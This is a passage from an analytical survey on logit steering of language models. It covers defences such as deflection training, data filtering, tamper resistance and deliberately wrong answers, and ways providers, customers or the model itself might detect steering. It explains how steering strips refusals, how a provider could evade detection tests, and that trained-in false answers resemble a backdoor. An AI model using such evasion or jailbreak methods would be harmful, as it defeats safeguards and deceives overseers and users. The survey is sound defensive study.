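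They started with the 100 requests in MaliciousInstruct and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as a harmless question on the same topic. Another model then wrote pairs of answers, each pair beginning with the same one of 34 agreeable phrases. The preferred answer, $y^+$, dealt with the harmless question, and the rejected answer, $y^-$, dealt with the harmful request. This gave 3,400 pairs, of which 2,890 went into training. For each pair, the training minimises

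$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \beta \ln \pi(y^- \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and λ are constants. The first term rewards the model for making the safe answer more probable than the harmful one. Both answers begin with the same phrase, so its probability cancels out and the comparison depends only on what follows. The second term makes the whole safe answer more probable, including its agreeable opening.

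The table shows results on the 520 AdvBench requests, judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack changed the model's own scores throughout the answer to favour compliance and discourage refusals.

| Attack success rate (%) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, original model | 0.0 | 6.2 | 36.2 |
| No attack, with deflection | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Attack, original model | 92.6 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
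| Attack, with recovery training | 59.4 | – | – |
| Attack, with deflection | 34.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Deflection clearly beat recovery training on Llama 2, though more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. The attack used no small guide, so the result may not carry over to logit steering. An attack that only suppresses refusals doesn't stop the model from changing the subject, but a hostile guide also raises the scores of words that belong in a harmful answer, so it might pull the model back to the original request. However, the guide's influence might fade before the deflection begins. The test may also have favoured the defence, because the attack forced an opening much like the phrases used in training.

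The result also depends heavily on the training objective. With the same data, 72.6% of attacks on Llama 3.2 succeeded after direct preference optimisation, compared with 8.5% after training with the objective above. Rachidy and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may arise because direct preference optimisation only compares the two answers, so it can make the harmful answer less likely without making the safe one likely.

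Scores on four short tests of general ability changed little, and some rose. Each test has only 100 questions, too few to detect a small loss. Without an attack, the models still refused most harmful requests, but Llama 3.2's refusal rate fell from 95.8% to 85.6%. This drop is to be expected from training that makes agreeable openings more probable.

Deflection also makes the model a little less honest than refusing would, because the model promises to help and then answers something else without saying so. Most readers would notice, but someone whose legitimate question the model mistook for a harmful one might be confused.

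### What an adversary has to supply

There is a general argument that no training can fully protect a model if an adversary controls its decoding. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so some correction to the scores can produce any text at all. If the adversary wants the next token to follow a distribution $q$, adding

$$c_i = \ln q_i - z_i$$

to each logit $z_i$ gives exactly that distribution, whatever the training did to the logits.

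The argument is valid, but it applies equally to a model that has learned nothing. To calculate this correction, the adversary must already know what the next token should be. Someone who knows that for every token doesn't need the model, so the important question is how much of the answer the adversary has to supply.

Information theory gives a rough way to count this. Picking out an answer that a model gives with probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits, or yes-or-no choices. Suppose a model without safety training gives each token of a correct 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, so the whole answer takes 100 bits. Shallow safety training might make the first token a thousand times less likely, which adds only about 10 bits, all at that token. A defence that cut the probability of every token to 0.125 would add 200 bits, spread over the whole answer.

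A small guide may easily supply even 200 bits if they all amount to the same instruction to comply. It can learn to comply without knowing anything about the subject, so defences that only change a model's willingness to answer are very vulnerable to steering.

It is harder for steering to supply facts that the large model lacks. Suppose the large model has not learned the answer to a question and gives each of four plausible answers a probability of 0.25. A guide pair whose two models differ only in their willingness to comply raises all four probabilities by about the same factor, so the answers are still equally likely after rescaling. To favour the right answer, the guide would need to have learned it in training, as the guide trained on recent news had when it steered GPT-3.5. But then the attacker could get the fact from the guide alone.

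### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can remove documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with models of 6.9 billion weights. Their filter searched each document for words from a blocklist. One version removed every document with at least two of those words, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In another, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

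The researchers tested knowledge with questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons but are not themselves dangerous. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

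Filtering single tokens can be more precise than removing whole documents, because a harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computation. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but these models are very small by current standards.

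The filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. It answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. A model that lacks medical knowledge can therefore still mislead people if it answers anyway. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could learn to refuse medical questions, and that this training generalised better than it did on an unfiltered model, so developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

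Removing knowledge from a model also takes it away from legitimate users, more completely than any safety training does. A model that knows no medicine can't help a doctor with medical questions. A real filter would cover a narrower subject, but dangerous biology is hard to separate from ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could give trusted users a separate database of the missing information.

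That suggestion depends on a weakness of filtering. Filtered models can still use information in the prompt, and those tested by O'Brien and colleagues did well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A person who already has the passage may not gain much from a model that repeats it, though a capable model could also explain it or combine it with other sources.

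*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that concentrates the unwanted knowledge in one part of the network during training and then removes that part. The experiments are a proof of concept with small models and harmless subjects, such as Spanish. According to the paper, the method will probably have the same weakness when someone supplies the missing information.

Filtering would also do little about harms that need no special knowledge. For example, a large model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a fraudulent one, so a guide only has to make it comply. O'Brien and colleagues found that an existing model trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies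 such as rudeness or compliance.

### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who can steer an open-weight model can also retrain it, so a defence that stops only steering would not protect the model for long. Tamper resistance is a model's ability to keep its safeguards when someone changes its weights or internal activity. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongReject score, which measures compliance with harmful requests, above 0.74 out of 1.

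They also applied seven published defences to three models with about 8 billion weights each, and none withstood all the attacks. Two of the defences cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score from around 0.4 to less than 0.1, yet tampering still produced harmful answers. TAR, a defence that simulates tampering during training, lowered the worst StrongReject score by 0.12 in one published model. That model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the original, although part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format.

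Hossain and colleagues point out that papers introducing such defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best ones last only several hundred. A likely reason, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), is that current safeguards leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place.

These tests did not include filtered models, which attackers have to teach the missing knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to slow this teaching by combining filtering with gradient ascent. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and took one step that made medical text less probable after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

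| Defence | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At 1 billion weights, the combined method required 20 times as much retraining as filtering documents alone. It did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. The model's loss rose by 4.09 on medical questions and by 0.59 on biology questions. Document filtering raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44, and token filtering raised it by 1.01.

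Every defence still failed quickly. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The figure in *Deep Ignorance* is much higher, at 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can get better at this by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about specific facts. The unfiltered model is also small, at 1 billion weights, so it is not hard to match.

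O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much either, and that someone who can run 100 training steps can easily run thousands. They think finding good training data may be harder for an attacker. Those who developed the biology questions and related documents reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and material about real weapons could be harder to obtain.

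### Wrong answers as a defence

If an attacker can remove a model's refusals, the developer might try to make the resulting answers useless. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to give plausible answers with a critical error once someone edits their weights to remove the refusals. The training simulates such an edit and rewards false answers only in the edited state. In a harmless trial, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to write a marker phrase in 99.98% of its answers after the edit and 0.55% before it.

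The full method met its targets on seven of eight models. A judge rated 51% to 90% of those models' answers to new hazardous requests as containing a fatal error, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. The protection is incomplete because correct information remains in the model. Russinovich compared 64 answers to each request and recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on the Qwen3 model, and for considerably more on some others.

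O'Brien and colleagues tried a simpler approach, adding false documents about biology to the training of their filtered models, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. In some cases, the false documents even raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject.

Making a model give deliberately false answers is the least honest of these defences. Someone using an edited model for legitimate research, or without knowing it was edited, might get a dangerous error with no warning. A false procedure can also be hazardous itself, and Russinovich writes that using the technique safely would require stronger checks on the false content. The technique also resembles a backdoor, so auditors would need to tell a developer's intended deception from a malicious one.

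The defence would probably not stop logit steering. The training keeps the unedited model's behaviour as close as possible to the original, so the defence has no effect on jailbreaks that work through the prompt. Steering also leaves the weights unedited, so a hostile guide would probably get the model's ordinary answers, without the planted errors.

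## Can anyone detect that a model is being steered?

Steering could leave traces in the text, in the requests that reach a service, or in the large model's processing. A provider can examine all three, but a customer or reader usually has only the text. When the model runs on a private machine, no outside monitor is present, so only the model itself could detect the steering.

No published study seems to have tested whether anyone can detect steering by small models. The available evidence comes from related problems, such as checking whether a service runs the model it advertises, or whether a model can identify words that someone else inserted into its answer.

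### The likelihood test

Someone who has both the large model and the suspected guides can compare how likely a text is with steering and without it. For a text with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p_{\text{steered}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{large}}(y_t)}$$

where each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. A positive total favours steering.

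In the guardrail example, steering lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.70 to 0.12, raised that of "Sorry" from 0.20 to 0.83, and lowered that of "Well" from 0.10 to 0.05. Each "Sorry" adds 1.42 to the total, while each "Sure" subtracts 1.76 and each "Well" subtracts 0.66. If the text is steered, the total grows by an average of about 0.93 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per token, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1 requires a total of 6.9 nats, or about eight such tokens.

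This is only an illustration, because a real answer does not have eight consecutive tokens at which the model chooses whether to refuse. A hostile guide acts mainly on the opening of an answer. Suppose the expected evidence starts at 0.93 nats and halves with every token. Then even an endless answer provides only 1.86 nats on average, a likelihood ratio of about 6 to 1, and the tester needs about four answers to reach 1,000 to 1. If one text in 10,000 is steered, a text with a ratio of 1,000 to 1 still has only a 9% chance of being steered.

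The tester also needs the exact prompt, including any hidden instructions, because the probabilities depend on it. A reader who finds a text online rarely has the prompt, and someone may have edited the text.

Text that looks unlikely for the original model could also have come from a fine-tuned copy, and no amount of text removes this ambiguity, because steering imitates fine-tuning. If the reference guide were the large model itself, steering at α = 1 would reproduce the tuned guide's distribution exactly. With small guides the match is looser, but the ambiguity remains.

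### When nobody knows the guide

Without the guides, the tester can't calculate $p_{\text{steered}}$, and can only check whether the text has a higher average surprisal ($-\ln p$ per token) under the large model than the model's own text would. In the guardrail example, the average is 0.80 nats for the large model's own choices and 1.49 for the steered ones. After ten steered tokens, the total excess is about three standard deviations, which is unlikely to be chance. If the text also includes 190 ordinary tokens with the same spread, the excess falls to 0.7 standard deviations, which is within normal variation.

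Steering can make text less surprising, in which case a test for unusually surprising text would miss it. For example, if a guide pair raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.70 to 0.95 and lowered the other two options to 0.03 and 0.02, the average surprisal would drop to 0.43 nats.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, applies a test of this kind to providers that may be secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. The customer runs the advertised open-weight model locally and gives each answer the score

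$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is a token's surprisal, $H_t$ is the surprisal the model would expect at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance.

Detection is difficult because honest providers also change the output. They choose their own temperatures, add instructions, or penalise repeated words, which itself adjusts the logits. The test therefore searches for the temperature at which the whole batch's scores balance out around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would explain.

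On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a provider replaced 10% of its answers, the test caught it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, the test never caught the substitution.

A provider that steers a model might evade this test in two ways. If it steered every answer, the temperature adjustment could hide part of the change. If it steered only the openings of a few answers, the unsteered tokens that followed would weaken the evidence.

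### Testing what a service runs

A customer can also compare two collections of answers without calculating any probabilities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, and measured how similar the answers were within each collection and between the two. Their best measure of similarity, $k$, simply counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the collections is

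$$\mathbb{E}[k(\text{trusted}, \text{trusted}')] + \mathbb{E}[k(\text{service}, \text{service}')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\text{trusted}, \text{service})]$$

For one token in the guardrail example, two samples from the unsteered large model match 54% of the time, two steered samples match 70% of the time, and a steered sample matches an unsteered one 26% of the time. The distance is 0.54 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.26, which comes to about 0.73 with the unrounded percentages. It would be zero if the service did not steer.

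With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included quantization (storing the weights less precisely) and a watermark, which adds 2.5 to the logits of a changing subset of the vocabulary so that software can later recognise the text. The watermark is the closest thing to logit steering that anyone has tested in this way. The test detected it well, so adjustments to the logits can be visible from outside.

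But a watermark affects nearly every token, whatever the subject. Guides that differ only in their safety training would mostly cancel out on the test's prompts, which asked for continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs. A customer would need to ask questions on which the provider was likely to steer. Side effects of tuning might make steering slightly easier to detect on unrelated prompts. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on code, the test detected the change on the Wikipedia prompts more than half the time after only 42 training steps, and a tuned guide probably has similar side effects.

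A failed test shows that two distributions differ, but not why. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. Some may have used quantization or made mistakes in their decoding software. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a different system prompt or decoding setting can also make a provider fail such tests when it hasn't swapped the model. A customer would have to rule out these explanations before concluding that the model was being steered.

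Monitoring is much cheaper where a service still returns log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token and averaged the reported log-probabilities. This revealed changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It should also reveal steering that begins between two checks, provided the service reports the log-probabilities it samples from. A provider could report the large model's original log-probabilities while sampling from the steered ones. The customer could detect this by comparing the chosen tokens with their reported probabilities, since tokens with low reported probabilities would appear too often.

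The most sensitive check repeats the sampling with the same random numbers. Many decoding programs sample by adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. If the customer knows the seed that generated those numbers, a trusted copy of the model should choose almost exactly the same tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched and that small numerical errors caused the remaining differences.

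Suppose the random numbers for "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" are 0.3, 0.5 and −0.2. Added to the large model's log-probabilities, they give totals of −0.06, −1.11 and −2.50, so an honest service must return "Sure". With steering, the totals are −1.81, 0.31 and −3.16, so the service returns "Sorry". The customer receives a token whose unsteered total is 1.05 below that of "Sure", a gap far larger than rounding errors would normally explain.

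This method detected quantization to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. With one Llama model, it detected a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 within a few thousand tokens. In the proxy-tuning experiments, steering changed the model's top-ranked token at 14% to 25% of steps, so the method should detect steering sooner, but nobody has tested this. The provider has to agree on a seed unless the customer uses greedy decoding. Either way, someone trustworthy needs a copy of the weights, so customers can't check a closed model by themselves.

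Some other verification methods, which compare compressed records of the model's internal activity with those from a trusted copy, would miss steering completely. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such records show only that the right model processed the text. A steered service passes because the large model does process every token, and the steering happens afterwards.

### What the provider can see

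When a customer does the steering, the provider is in the best position to detect it. The customer has to send a separate request for every token, so the provider would see a long series of requests, each one token longer than the last and asking for a single token and its scores. Few ordinary users would produce that pattern, but harmless proxy-tuning would look the same, and an attacker could spread the requests over several accounts. If the customer uses logit bias instead, the provider can see the adjustment in the request.

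The provider can also apply the surprisal test to these requests. It knows the probability its model gave to every token the customer chose, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the prompt or guess the temperature. A classifier that checks outputs can flag harmful text regardless of how the customer obtained it.

Checks on the prompt would be less useful. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found that attack prompts shift the model's scores for the first token of its answer, and often make them less certain. A customer who steers the model can send an ordinary prompt, which doesn't shift those scores.

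Providers don't always notice problems with their own decoding, either. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that systematically blocked the most likely tokens. The bug put stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and went undetected for weeks.

### Signs of harm during generation

A provider can also look for signs that the model classifies its text as harmful even while generating it. Jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a warning that it is illegal. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* uses this tendency in a detector called SafeProbing. At a random 20% of steps, the program adds "Note that this is" to the answer so far, without showing it to the user, and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". It stops the answer if those words have an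 average loss below 2.0, or a probability above about 0.14 per token.

The researchers tested SafeProbing against seven jailbreaks on two chat models with about 7 billion weights each. Qwen2.5 answered 31.0% of the attacks safely without any defence and 95.1% with SafeProbing. A Mistral model with weaker safety training went from 12.3% to 98.2%. SafeProbing therefore stopped roughly 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Qwen2.5, and 98% on the Mistral model. It also blocked some of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, 18 on Qwen2.5 and 11 on the Mistral model.

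These results come from checking each answer with a slightly fine-tuned copy of the model. The original models did nearly as well when they checked their own answers, so most of the signal was already there before the extra training. On three of the jailbreaks, they raised the share of safe answers to 90.3% for Qwen2.5 and 87.4% for Mistral, compared with 93.1% and 97.8% for the fine-tuned copies. The original models also blocked 23 and 17 harmless questions, respectively.

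The timing of the checks mattered a lot for Qwen2.5. Against one jailbreak, a check at the end of the answer raised the share of safe answers from 26.7% to 28.8%, while checks at 5% of the steps raised it to 93.1%.

The paper describes the signal as a latent awareness that the drive for fluent text suppresses. A simpler explanation is that a model can classify text as harmful and still continue it, because the probability that it calls the text illegal partway through a sentence is different from the probability that it stops. Under either explanation, the signal should still be present during logit steering, since the large model processes the harmful text with its weights unchanged. The experiments covered only prompt-based jailbreaks, so this is still a prediction.

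SafeProbing detects harm, whether or not steering caused it. It would not detect a guide pair that made a model flatter its users or favour a product.

### Can the model tell?

Logit steering changes the scores after the model has produced them, so it affects the model only when the chosen token comes back as input at the next step. The model's input therefore resembles a text in which someone else wrote some of the words.

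*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested a crude version of this on 19 open-weight models. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", before the model continued. Average surprisal then rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats per token. Yet fewer than 0.1% of the answers stated that someone had substituted a word. Between 1% and 46%, depending on the model, mentioned that a word was out of place, usually with a wrong explanation. For example, one answer treated "Rowboat" as the model's own mistake and apologised for it.

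The rise in surprisal is weak evidence of recognition, because text becomes harder to predict after a nonsensical word, no matter who wrote the word. Most answers (62% to 97%) became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. Steering changes text more subtly, because it mostly picks tokens to which the large model already gives a reasonable probability.

There is better evidence that models process their own text differently. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read answers written by themselves and by the others. Each model was more certain about the next token when reading its own answer. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. Strengthening that signal made the model less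 certain about the next token.

Steered tokens are often surprising, so this signal might respond to steering, but it would also respond to a high temperature. It seems to play no part when a model is asked directly whether someone else began its answer. G. and Lindsey found that a Llama model judges this by comparing the answer with what it was going to write. When they replaced the stored information about the user's question after the answer was finished, the model's judgment changed.

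*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found a similar mechanism in Claude Opus 4.1. When Lindsey forced the model to answer with a random word such as "bread", it usually described the word afterwards as an accident. It more often described the word as intentional if Lindsey had also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" before the answer. Logit steering inserts no such pattern, so the mismatch between plan and output would remain. But a plausible opening such as "Sure" conflicts with the plan much less obviously than "bread" does.

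In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how often models notice plausible insertions. They found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster video games, inserted text arguing for the other choice, and then asked the model whether all the words were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an unaltered answer. With the most explicit prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

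Models rarely mention tampering unless asked. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the inserted text. Models' reports can also be unreliable. On a set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful work.

Differences in writing style were a major clue, and insertions that imitated the model's own answers were harder to detect. Steering may also be harder to detect, because the large model writes most of a steered answer in its usual style.

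Reasoning models did no better at detecting changes to their reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models. Even when warned that someone might have altered the text, the models usually scored only slightly above chance, and without the warning they did no better than guessing. They often failed to notice when the second half of their reasoning had been deleted.

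### Noticing without resisting

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity directly, which gives the model more to detect than logit steering does, but detection is still uncommon. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 identified an inserted concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions Lindsey found. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered a 70-billion-weight Llama model off topic, and it openly corrected itself in 3.8% of cases. They note that such resistance could interfere with helpful as well as hostile steering, because the model can't tell them apart.

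Training can improve detection considerably. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report activation steering. The best detected 95.5% of cases involving concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms, while the untrained models detected about 8% at most. The skill carried over only to interventions that resembled those used in training, so a model trained to recognise one guide pair might miss another.

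Learning to detect steering also didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested five models on factual questions, and all five became easier to steer towards a wrong answer after the detection training. One also complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%, probably because the fine-tuning had eroded its safety training.

Logit steering can also make a model's own reports of interference unreliable, because the model can produce them only in words, and whoever controls the decoding can lower the scores of those words as easily as any others.
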